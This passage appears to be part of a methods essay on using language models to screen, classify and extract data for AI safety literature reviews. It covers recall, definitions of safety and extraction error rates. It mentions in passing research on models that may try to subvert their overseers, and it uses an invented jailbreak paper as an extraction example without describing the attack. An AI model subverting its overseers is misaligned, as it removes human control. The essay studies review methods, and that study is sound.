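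Changing the prompt can affect recall much more than that. In a 2026 test that Huotala and colleagues cite, GPT-5.1 screened 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews with recall between 32% and 72%, depending on the set-up. In another test, changing the answer scale from five points to ten had a significant effect.

The number of records submitted at once may also affect how well a model screens them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* used 1,131 records from a psychology review of the social meaning of gaze. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the papers known to be eligible when it received about 100 records at a time, but 67% when it received them all in one file. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop. The researchers did not design the test to isolate batch size, so something else may have contributed. By contrast, *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art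 Large Language Model Performance* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could screen large batches without much loss of performance. Until someone explains the difference, smaller batches are the safer choice, and they make skipped records easier to notice.

The same set-up can give different answers on different days. The psychologists ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same prompt and files of about 100 records. The runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 eligible papers, but they disagreed on 94 records, and 29 of the eligible papers appeared in only one run. López-Pineda and colleagues varied the setting that controls randomness and found that GPT-4o mini kept 45 relevant papers every time, though they may not have been the same 45.

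A model's training data may also have included the answers. This could affect both the Cochrane test and the software engineering benchmark, because they use published reviews. Memorized answers can't have helped the newer models much on the benchmark, given how many relevant papers they missed. The psychologists could not check whether GPT-5.4 had been trained on the papers it screened, but it can't have been trained on their decisions about those papers, because they ran the model before finishing the review.

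Testing a model on a review in progress avoids the leak but usually means fewer labels, made by fewer people. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at seven recent screening systems. Three were tested against existing or ongoing systematic reviews, and four against labels the researchers made themselves, in one case with a single expert.

### How often people miss papers

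People miss eligible papers too, so a recall of 83% is not necessarily poor. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, the review's lead screened every record alone and missed 54 of the 316 eligible papers, or 17%. Four trained students who divided the records between them missed 56. Both rates are higher than the 13% that Scherbakov and colleagues cite for a single screener, but the best person in the Cochrane test missed 22.5%. Choi and colleagues examined ten disagreements between people and models and found two human mistakes.

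One GPT-5.4 run was therefore about as good as one person on this review. The lead spent almost 20 hours screening, while a GPT-5.4 run needed perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. The comparison changes when the team uses two screeners and keeps every record that either one selects.

| Screening | Eligible papers found (of 316) | Records kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 262 | 477 |
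| GPT-5.4, first run | 261 | 493 |
| Lead and students | 310 | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4, both runs | 276 | 548 |

The students caught 48 of the 54 papers that the lead had missed, and GPT-5.4 caught 45 of them. A second GPT-5.4 run caught only 15 of the 55 that the first had missed. The two runs therefore missed 40 papers in common, compared with about nine expected if their errors had been independent. Replacing one of two people with the model made this review miss three more papers, and replacing both with repeated runs of the same model would have made it miss 34 more.

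All these recall figures are probably too high. The researchers read a paper in full only if the lead, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run or a Gemini 3 run had kept it, so nobody knows how many eligible papers all four missed. The lead also made every full-text decision alone. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 records that the other four had all dropped, and two of these seemed to deserve being read in full.

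### What carries over to AI safety

There is very little direct evidence on how well language models screen AI safety papers. Huotala and colleagues summarise 18 earlier screening tests, none of them on AI safety, and the one they list under artificial intelligence used medical abstracts. Neither *Guardians and Offenders* nor the Shallow Review reports recall measured against independent human screening. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* comes closer because its authors checked the papers the model excluded, but they presumably knew the model's decisions.

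Precision should be higher than in the Cochrane test, because relevant papers are less rare. Ulurmak and Kurban included 17% of the records they screened. *Guardians and Offenders* included 12%, and kept about half of the papers its model had passed. An AI safety team is therefore unlikely to have to read 250 records for each relevant one, unless its search is far broader than these.

Recall is harder to predict. The psychology review is probably a better guide than a review of drug trials, because deciding whether a paper is about the social meaning of gaze takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether one is about AI safety. On that basis, a single run of a good model would probably miss at least one in six relevant papers, and the software engineering results suggest it could miss more than half. Safety reviews also tend to cover very recent work, which a model is less likely to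 have seen in training than the studies in an old Cochrane review.

A team can test a model's recall on its own review with a moderate amount of work. In a collection like Ulurmak and Kurban's, with 2,207 records, a random sample of 350 would contain about 59 relevant papers. If the model found them all, that would support a claim of 95% recall. At 89 seconds a record, two people could each label the full sample in about nine hours.

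## Sorting papers by topic when "AI safety" has no agreed definition

Testing a screener against human decisions only makes sense if people agree on what counts as relevant, and for AI safety they often don't. Some researchers use the term for work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, while others include anything that makes AI systems more dependable. This matters most when someone uses a model to count papers, because the model will apply either definition to tens of thousands of abstracts and produce a count that looks exact.

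### A count of 69,290 conference papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They argue more broadly that AI safety research neglects anti-Black racism, and they intended the count to show where work on racial harm gets published. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

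Silva and Oduro used language models because keywords such as "alignment" and "bias" have several meanings. The model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes, according to its main focus:

- **AI safety:** aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- **AI ethics:** harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.
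- **Reliability and explainability:** robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

The definition of safety follows AI companies' frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would make the companies act. Silva and Oduro chose this definition because it governs what companies do. They note that it is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and systemic risks.

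Further rules deal with borderline papers. An attack on a chatbot's safeguards counts as safety, but an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability. Research on how a network represents concepts counts as safety, even if it uses a toy network, while research on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. Papers on social bias in language models also count as ethics, unless they mainly treat bias as a safety problem of the most advanced models. These rules are defensible, but another team could reasonably have chosen different ones.

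DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, first screened every paper, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when unsure. It kept 3,172 safety candidates and 5,202 ethics candidates. A second version of the model then read only these candidates, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of difficult cases. It scored the safety or ethics concern 1 if it was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals, and 3 if it was the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Running the long prompt only on the candidates cut the cost by about 81%.

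The second stage could remove a paper but not reclassify it. The model recorded any class it rated a better fit, but the paper kept its original class. A safety paper that the first stage had put in general machine learning therefore could not be reclassified as safety.

### What the checks could and couldn't find

Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4 26B, repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models made the same decision to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. This agreement is high, but disagreement on 2% of the whole collection would affect nearly 1,400 papers, which is a lot compared with the 8,374 that the first stage kept.

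The models agreed less about motivation. They gave the same answer for 85% of the candidates, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because 77% of the candidates passed this step. That imbalance lowers kappa but not Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79. Even so, the published figures imply that Gemma would have kept more than half of the papers that the study's model removed here. The models agreed much more on a paper's topic group, with a kappa of 0.83. A paper's topic is probably easier to judge than how much safety motivated the work, since an abstract can mention safety in one sentence to justify work done for other reasons.

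The motivation step has a large effect on the growth figure. Silva and Oduro report that the share of safety papers before this step was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, and they treat the parallel lines as evidence that the trend is real. The rise in percentage points is about the same with or without the step. But the final share grew about 13-fold, while adding 1.5 points to both ends gives fourfold growth, from 2% to about 8%. The 13-fold figure depends on one of the labels the models agreed on least.

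One author then labelled all 131 cases, across 124 papers, in which the two models disagreed on a label that mattered to the findings. The author sided with the study's model in 96 of them, including 29 of the 34 disagreements about motivation, but sided with Gemma in 18 of the 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper. In all 18, the study's model had kept a paper it should have dropped, such as one on statistical bias. Such mistakes are to be expected from a first stage designed to include doubtful papers, and the second stage can correct them.

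This check can't reveal errors that the models share. The first-stage sample had 400 papers, and the author reviewed the 30 on which the models disagreed about whether to keep the paper. If both models had put a safety paper in general machine learning, it would be among the 370 that nobody reviewed. Models often make the same mistakes, and here such mistakes could change the count substantially. The first stage dropped about 60,900 papers, so if both models were wrong about 1% of them, the study lost about 600 safety and ethics papers.

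Silva and Oduro acknowledge this gap. They could have narrowed it by reading a random sample of the papers on which the models agreed. If none of 300 randomly sampled dropped papers had been dropped by mistake, the error rate among all dropped papers would be at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Chew and Williams propose a procedure that includes agreed cases for the same reason.

The author also labelled the papers using the study's own definitions, so the check measures how well the models applied those definitions, not whether other researchers would accept them.

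Some of Silva and Oduro's findings follow partly from how they define their classes. They found that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. But they define ethics as research on such harm, so a large difference was almost certain. No safety paper names Black communities, but Silva and Oduro class most work on racial bias as ethics. They recognise this problem and record the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its class. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. This is better evidence because reclassifying a paper wouldn't change its vocabulary.

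### The same papers under a broader definition

Roytburg and Miller (2025) had already classified many of the same papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to find out whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They found that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields.

One study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read these in batches of eight and removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. The prompt defined safety as making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and listed robustness and interpretability alongside alignment and catastrophic risk.

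Gemini's decisions in this filter also agreed closely with human labels. Two people labelled a sample of 120 decisions. Their agreement with Gemini was 0.91 and 0.94, and their kappa with each other was 0.93.

Silva and Oduro matched titles and found 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The table shows how papers in each of the earlier study's categories fared in Silva and Oduro's first stage, before the motivation step removed any.

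| Category in the earlier study | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies largely agree on which papers are about ethics, but the later study gave the safety label to only 27.3% of the papers that the earlier study had labeled safety. Although both teams had found that their models agreed well with a second opinion, each had tested only whether a model could apply that team's own definition.

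Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to the broader definition of safety in *Mind the Gap!*, which includes robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Their own scheme puts most work on these topics under reliability, which explains the 31.0% in that column. Counting the reliability class as safety would raise the overlap from 27% to 58%, and from 19% to 64% for the explainability papers.

Robustness and explainability don't explain why 32.1% of the papers, about 600, were classified as general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. There, a program learns by trial and error but avoids actions it has little data on. If so, about a third of the earlier study's safety papers were irrelevant, which would be surprising given how closely its two annotators agreed with Gemini. Alternatively,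 Silva and Oduro's first stage may have wrongly dropped many of them. Someone would have to read a sample of the 600 to find out.

The searches differed too. Only about 680 of the 3,172 papers with Silva and Oduro's safety label are among the shared papers, although a broader definition should capture most of the papers that a narrow one does. This is partly because *Mind the Gap!* has no 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its keyword filter probably dropped many others.

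Roytburg and Miller tested the filter on 225 labelled papers. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of unrelated NeurIPS papers. In the full run, only 13% of all NeurIPS papers passed the filter. The two NeurIPS rates are inconsistent, so the filter may have worked differently in the test, and the 91% may not apply to the full run.

### How large the field is

The overlap between the studies shows how much the definition matters. *Mind the Gap!* labels 2,226 of the shared papers as safety or explainability. About 580 of these are safety papers under Silva and Oduro's definition, or about 1,320 if the reliability class is included.

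The statement that safety made up 6.4% of conference papers in 2025 means little without the definition of safety used. A broader definition that included robustness would probably make the growth look smaller, because robustness was already an established research topic in 2020 and would raise the starting figure.

A single rule about what counts as safety can matter as much as the overall definition. Silva and Oduro report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. About 417 of those safety papers are on interpretability and related work on understanding models. If they counted as a separate field, safety would have 865 papers and ethics would remain ahead. Safety would still have grown from about 15 papers in 2020, so the evidence that it is growing fast is much firmer than the evidence that it has overtaken ethics.

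The choice of sources also affects the count. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control, research on getting useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Adding papers on scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities and biological risk brings the total to 28 in six years. They conclude from this that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Arb Research, whose review includes preprints and forum posts, lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone, so conference papers are a poor guide to how much of this research exists.

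Arb Research uses a third definition, which covers technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It excludes misuse and policy, both of which Silva and Oduro include. This definition isn't simply broader or narrower than the others, so no single correction would make the three counts comparable.

### Three comparisons with people

Comparisons with human coders can show which categories are hard for models. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers from six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. Claude Sonnet 5, Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 and one of the researchers followed the same instructions and could assign a paper to more than one of six categories.

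Kappa between the person and each model was 0.88 for privacy. It was lowest for "Machine Ethics & Safety", at 0.53 with Sonnet and 0.51 with Nova Lite. Overall accuracy was above 90%, but a coder who never assigned any of the six categories would have been right 82% of the time. This is because each paper needed six yes-or-no decisions, and only 153 of the 864 final answers were "yes".

The safety category was hard to apply partly because of how the team defined it. The table compares where the three schemes put the same topics.

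| Topic | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Robustness |
| How a model works internally | Safety | Safety | Explainability |
| Whether a model is truthful | Safety | Reliability | Truthfulness |
| Robustness of a narrow model | Safety | Reliability | Robustness |
| Social bias in language models | Ethics | Usually ethics | Fairness |
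| Privacy-preserving training | Ethics | Ethics | Privacy |

Gupta and colleagues put much of what others call safety in a separate category and merged the rest with machine ethics. The merged category covers alignment, refusals and safeguards, which all overlap with the neighbouring categories. For example, a paper on attacks that weaken a model's safeguards concerns both safety and robustness. The instructions allowed both labels, but coders could still disagree about whether the second one applied.

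Only one person labelled the papers, so a kappa of 0.5 could reflect either weak models or a category on which two people would also disagree. The kappa is also imprecise because the final category has only 20 papers. All three coders agreed completely on 87 of the 144 papers, and the same person settled the other 57. As in Silva and Oduro's check, nobody re-examined the agreed cases.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoided the question of what counts as safety by using the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository as a fixed list. It studied which of these risks 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge in public.

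A model first sorted 13,999 search results by relevance. It agreed with 80% of 86 human decisions, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Saeri and colleagues accepted this because the model only made recommendations. A person decided on every record, reading the recommended inclusions in full and scanning the recommended exclusions for mistakes.

The team then searched the 539 chosen documents for keywords, had a language model code each matching passage against the 24 risks, and reviewed the resulting 4,800 labels, one for each risk at each of the 200 companies. The review could correct the model's misreadings, but the model would never have seen a passage that contained none of the keywords.

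The results list each risk separately, so readers can decide for themselves which ones count as safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 15% acknowledged misalignment and 85% acknowledged discrimination. A single figure for companies that acknowledge "AI safety risks" would be low or high depending on whether discrimination counted. Reviewers of research papers can do the same by using narrow categories and publishing the count for each. Silva and Oduro did this within safety and ethics, using 39 subcategories, but they didn't divide the reliability class, so readers can't add only its robustness papers to the safety total.

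Graded judgements may be harder for models than yes-or-no ones. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five open-weight models compare policy documents from governments and other bodies. Each model scored pairs of documents from 0 to 5 for similarity on each of 15 kinds of safety activity, such as testing or sharing information about incidents. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs.

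On average, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points. In the published scores, any two researchers differed by about 0.8 points on average. A program that gave every comparison a score of 2 would have differed from the researchers by 1.1 points, so the best models were at most slightly better than a constant guess.

Semitsu and colleagues point out that their prompts had no detailed scoring guide or worked examples, which may explain part of the gap. Reading the same summaries and comparison before scoring may also have increased agreement among the researchers. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of researcher, so a team that used only one model would have obtained results specific to that model.

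The experiment didn't test the sorting. ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted the activities from each document and assigned them to the 15 categories, and the researchers kept its answers fixed. Mistakes at that step would affect the scores, because a pair automatically scores 0 if either document has nothing in a category.

The sorting prompt requires the model to choose a single category for each activity. If the model's confidence is below 0.6, it must also mark the case as ambiguous and name its second choice. Reviewers of AI safety papers could use the same rule to list the papers that might change category under a slightly different definition, although a model's stated confidence isn't always reliable.

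### Letting a model draw up the categories

In all these studies, people wrote the categories and models applied them. Arb Research tried to have a model revise the categories of its annual review from the bottom up to fit the papers it had collected, but reports that "the results weren't very good". It also tried automated clustering, which groups papers by similarity, and was unhappy with those results too.

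The team therefore drafted a taxonomy by hand, using the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first papers it had collected. It then divided about 70 research agendas among its members, who split some and merged others.

Arb Research doesn't describe what was wrong with the automated versions, but its idea of an agenda suggests two difficulties. Papers can belong to the same agenda because they share methods or aims, or because of who leads the work and who collaborates. Papers linked only by the people involved needn't have similar abstracts, so a program that compares texts may not group them. A paper can also belong to several agendas at once, which many clustering methods don't allow.

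The right categories also depend on what readers need. In 2025, Arb Research switched from dividing papers mainly into "control" and "understanding" to dividing them mainly into "black-box" work, which studies a model without looking inside it, and "white-box" work, which looks inside. Both divisions are reasonable, and a reviewer can't tell from the papers alone which is better.

This makes a taxonomy harder to test than a set of labels, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A team could still check whether a taxonomy is usable by having two people independently sort the same papers into the model's categories. Low agreement would show that the boundaries are unclear. The team could also give the model two random halves of the collection and see whether it proposes similar categories for each. Arb Research reports no such measurements and used 2025 models, so its experience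 is weak evidence about what current models can do.

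## Extracting data from papers, and the errors that result

After screening papers for relevance to AI safety, a reviewer needs to extract their findings. When a language model does this, its mistakes are hard to notice, because a wrong number in a finished table looks just like a right one.

### Filling in a form

Suppose a team is reviewing an invented paper on a jailbreak that hides harmful requests inside a fake legal contract. The paper's authors try 200 requests on two invented models, Lark 2 and Heron 70B, and allow up to five attempts at each request. A footnote gives the version of Lark 2 as March 2026. A language model, which the authors don't name, judges whether each response is harmful, and two of the authors check 100 of its judgements. The abstract mentions only the highest success rate, 84%. The full results are in a table:

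| | No attack | Attack | Attack with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lark 2 | 3% | 61% | 18% |
| Heron 70B | | 84% | 40% |

The team starts by defining its fields. "Attack success rate" is too vague, because the table has five percentages that could fit. The team decides to record one rate per model, with the attack and without the filter, and to note how many attempts the authors allowed. It defines sample size as the number of different requests. For the scoring method, it offers a short list of options, and every field can also take "not reported". A correct form would look like this:

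| Field | Lark 2 | Heron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | March 2026 | Not reported |
| Sample size | 200 requests | 200 requests |
| Attack success rate | 61% within five attempts | 84% within five attempts |
| Scoring method | Language model, partly checked by people | Language model, partly checked by people |

Software then converts the PDF to text. A PDF mainly records where each character goes on the page, so the software has to work out which numbers share a row or column. In the invented paper, the blank cell could disappear, which would leave Heron 70B with "84% 40%" and make 40% look like the second column's value. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) uploaded their PDFs to OpenAI and relied on its built-in converter. They warn that it may have lost parts of tables, footnotes, appendices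 and pages with several columns, so some of the errors they measured may have come from the conversion rather than the language model.

AI safety reviewers can often avoid this problem, because many preprints come with source files or a web version, and forum posts are already web pages. These formats keep table cells separate. Values that appear only in a chart are still a problem in any format.

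The team next asks the model for each value, along with the exact passage that supports it and the passage's location. The team should tell the model to answer "not reported" rather than work out a missing value, and should specify an output format that a program can read. Cinar and colleagues used software to repair faulty brackets and commas without changing any values, and ended up with readable output for all 536 papers. But they told the model not to explain its answers, so a person checking one would have had to find the supporting passage without help.

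A program can then search the converted text for each evidence quote, ignoring line breaks and hyphens. This check is necessary because models also get quotes wrong. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) evaluated answers, quotes and locations separately on 20 medical papers about anaesthesia. GPT-4 gave the right answer for 81% of the data points and the right quote for 80%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 60% and 54%. Both models are old, but the results show that asking for a quote doesn't guarantee a genuine or relevant one.

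A person checks the paper to settle any disagreement between two models, or between a model and another person. The team should keep both the original and final answers, since it needs both to calculate how often each extractor was wrong.

### Five ways to get a value wrong

The next table shows how a model could make five errors on the invented paper, and whether comparing the value with its evidence quote would reveal each one.

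| Error | What ends up in the form | Does the quote reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted value | Lark 2's version is "not reported", because the conversion lost the footnote | No, there is no quote to check |
| Invented value | The judge is "GPT-4o", a common choice in such papers | Yes, no genuine passage names the judge |
| Value attached to the wrong model | Lark 2's success rate is 84%, taken from the abstract | Only if the quote names the model |
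| Misread table | Heron 70B's success rate is 40% | Not if the quote comes from the damaged text |
| Inference presented as a report | The sample size is 1,000, from 200 requests times five attempts | Yes, no passage gives that number |

Some of these errors do more damage than others. Omitting a version number makes the review less informative, but wrongly reporting an 84% success rate for Lark 2 makes that model look much less safe than it is. Such errors may also bias a whole review in one direction. Abstracts tend to feature a paper's most striking result, so a language model that takes its numbers from them would overstate how well attacks work.

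The invented sample size of 1,000 would make the paper's result look more precise than it is. The researchers may have stopped after the first successful attempt at each request, and repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent anyway. The 95% margin of error around a 61% success rate is about 7 percentage points with 200 requests, but would appear to be about 3 with 1,000. A standard meta-analysis could then give the paper up to five times the weight it should have.

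### Measured error rates

Models do better with facts that a paper states outright than with categories that need judgement. Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education*, had three models extract 24 items from each of 112 papers on virtual characters used in teaching. Nine were facts that papers usually stated, such as how long the study lasted. The other 15 required the model to apply the researchers' own categories, such as the role the character played. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the human coder on 83% of the stated facts and 65% of the categories. Counting correct answers that were worded differently raised these figures to 85% and 70%.

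In an AI safety review, the papers would usually state the number of requests, but working out an attacker's level of access to a model often takes judgement, because authors describe their set-up without using the reviewer's categories. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately used prompts that an average researcher might write, so a team that tests and revises its prompts might do better.

Their results also suggest that models often supply a value where there is none, although the paper is inconsistent on this point. For stated facts, 7.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers fall into one group of errors. According to the text, the model answered "not reported" in these cases when the human coder had found a value. According to the table's labels, the model gave a value when the coder had found none. The labels are probably right, because the row totals are almost the same for both Gemini models,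 as they would be if the rows count the coder's answers, which were the same for both.

On that reading, when the coder found nothing, Gemini 1.5 Pro still supplied a value about 30% of the time for stated facts and about 80% of the time for categories. The second figure is especially worrying for AI safety reviews, because if a paper doesn't describe the attacker's access, the model may well enter the most plausible category instead of "not reported".

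Cinar and colleagues ran a larger test on 536 papers that simulate the spread of COVID-19. Their reference data came from an earlier review, in which pairs of trained people filled in 21 fields for each paper and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final human answers 78% of the time and GPT-5 matched them 82% of the time. The averages hide large differences between fields:

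| Field | GPT-4.1 matches people | GPT-5 matches people | Models match each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a standard documentation protocol | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Covers a specific region | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Code available for download | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| Builds on an existing simulation | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| Main purpose of the article | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Types of evaluation performed | 54% | 71% | 62% |
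| Authors' sub-disciplines | 32% | 37% | 49% |

GPT-5's advantage came largely from a few fields, such as the types of evaluation performed, and it was slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at extracting the article's main purpose. So a newer model with a better overall score may not be better at the fields a particular review needs.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the models extract data accurately. Every paper stated the purpose of its simulation, so both models scored 100% on that field, as would a program that always answered "yes". A model's blank answer also counted as correct if the human answer was blank. Models can therefore score well on fields that rarely apply, even if they miss many of the papers where those fields do apply.

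The scoring of free-text answers would be too lenient for AI safety. Cinar and colleagues divided the number of words that the two answers shared by the number of words in the shorter answer:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

Scoring an answer by the share of the shorter answer's words that appear in the longer one avoids penalising a model for shortening a citation. But it also gives a perfect score of 1 when the right answer is "GPT-4 Turbo" and the model writes "GPT-4". Those are different models, and their safety results may differ. A reviewer should require an exact match for version names, after allowing for spelling and punctuation.

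GPT-5's 82% isn't directly comparable with the 74% average agreement between people in the earlier review, because the 82% measures agreement with the final answer. If the third person always sided with one of the pair, each member of the pair matched the final answer about 87% of the time on average: 74% where they agreed, plus half of the remaining 26%. On this rough comparison, GPT-5 did a little worse than one trained person. The comparison favours the people because their own answers helped to set the standard, but the model got partial credit on some fields.

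A medical test produced much better figures. In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues describe a two-year, blinded programme at the consultancy where they work. The programme compared 51,352 extracted data points with human answers from completed reviews. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted a median of 92% of the data it should have found, and a median of 100% of what it extracted matched the human answers. The second figure apparently leaves out missing values, so the model still missed roughly one value in 12.

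Kharawala and colleagues found more missing values in papers with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant results. Losing non-significant results can bias a review in the same way as leaving them unpublished. Suppose six out of ten tests of a safeguard find that it cuts attack success by 20 percentage points, and four find no effect. The average reduction is 12 points. If a model misses two of the four null results, the average rises to 15, even though every number it extracted is correct.

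AI safety papers often have the features that caused these gaps. A single paper may test a dozen models against several attacks, with and without a safeguard, and report a hundred or more success rates. Clinical trials are also more alike than safety papers, and o3-mini was run with prompts written for each review. The medical figures therefore probably show what a carefully prepared system can do with standard papers, not what an AI safety team should expect.

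Evidence from psychology is less encouraging. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jansen and colleagues, who used eight models to extract 186 variables from more than 2,000 studies. Accuracy was unacceptable for 20% of the variables, and acceptable by some measures but not others for another 46%. Models also make errors when judging a study's quality. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a systematic review, found that models got between 10% and 56% of risk-of-bias assessments wrong, with a median of 27%.

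Reviewers should also check what a reported score measures. Arpini (2026) describes a system built around a small, 8-billion-parameter model that scored above 0.88 for precision and above 0.91 for recall on medical texts. These scores measure how similar the extracted text is in meaning to the reference text. "The attack succeeded in 61% of cases" and "The attack succeeded in 16% of cases" are very similar sentences, so a high score doesn't establish that the extracted numbers are right.

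GPT-5, the newest of the large commercial models in these tests, came out in August 2025, and current models may make fewer mistakes, particularly with tables. But at 82% accuracy per field, a team that extracts four fields per paper would get all four right for only about 45% of papers (0.82⁴), if the errors were independent.

### Two cases from AI safety

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and their partners, collected measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents, including government guidance, research reports and a proposed California law. The researchers used language models to find the measures in each document and suggest a category for each, with reasons. An author also extracted the measures by hand and compared the two lists for each document. Authors then reviewed every suggested category, and several cross-checked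 the results.

The models sometimes made up measures, combined separate ones or left some out. Saeri and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on the models for extraction, and people produced the final list of 831 measures. The models were more useful for suggesting categories. The team attributes this to authors reviewing every suggestion, so it isn't evidence that the suggestions were more accurate. The methods section doesn't name the models or give any error rates.

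Suggested categories are also easier to check, because a reviewer can read each measure and accept or change its category. To find a missing measure, the reviewer has to read the source document, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. Missing measures are especially hard to notice in long lists. The team extracted 203 measures from one US government document, and few readers would notice if a model had returned 190.

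Combining measures causes a problem here that didn't arise with the invented jailbreak paper, because the number of measures is itself a result. Saeri and colleagues report that 30% of the measures concern governance and oversight. If a model merged governance measures more often than technical ones, that share would fall even though the documents hadn't changed. A team that wants to count items has to define what makes two items separate before it starts, and people may find that hard to agree on too.

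The other case involves made-up titles in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Its entries list papers along with details such as the reasoning behind a line of research, the people involved, the funders and published critiques. One entry covers "neglected approaches", a line of research at the company AE Studio. A reader who described this work as their own commented on the review that the three papers in the entry had correct links but titles that didn't belong to any real publication. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist. Its web address contained "slug" and "example", which look like leftovers from a template.

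The reader suspected that text from a language model had got past the team's checks, and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The titles fit that explanation, since they were plausible mixtures of themes from AE Studio's work. When another reader asked how much AI had helped write the post, one of the review's authors replied that the team had written it "entirely" themselves, and linked to an account of how they had used models. That reply doesn't explain the titles. A later copy of the entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists a paper with its full title and named authors. The team may have corrected the entry, but the copy doesn't mention a correction.

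Four bad items in a review with about 800 links would be a low error rate if there were no others. They are still useful evidence about checking, because the team had asked about 60 people in the field to check the draft. The person who reported the problem knew the papers' correct titles. Someone who only clicked the links would have reached real papers and might not have compared the titles.

A simple program could have caught all four by opening each link, reporting any that failed, and comparing the title on the page with the title in the review. Better still, a team can copy titles, authors and dates from the web page or database record, so that no model has to write them.

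### Using a second model as a check

A team can also run two models and have a person look only at the papers on which they disagree. Cinar and colleagues' results show how well this would have worked for their yes-or-no fields. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of papers on which each model differs from the human answer, and *d* the share on which the models differ from each other. If two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one of them matches the human answer. The share of papers on which both models differ from it is therefore

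(*a* + *b* − *d*) / 2

A person who reviews only the disagreements would never see these papers. The table gives the formula's results for three fields, with GPT-5 as the main extractor and GPT-4.1 as the check.

| Field | GPT-5 differs from people | Papers sent to a person | GPT-5 differences never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a specific region | 6.5% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Builds on an existing simulation | 20.0% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
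| Code available for download | 12.9% | 10.6% | 11.6% |

The check catches about three-quarters of GPT-5's differences from the human answers for region, but only a tenth for code availability. The two models gave the same answer, and it differed from the human one, on about 62 of the 536 papers.

Cinar and colleagues suggest that such cases may point to mistakes in the human data. People can easily overlook a link to code in a footnote, but both models could also have missed the same link. The researchers acknowledge that shared training data, the prompt or the converter might explain why the models agree. They describe the idea as a possible check that they haven't yet proved. Reading the 62 papers would settle the question for this field.

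### Whether people catch the errors

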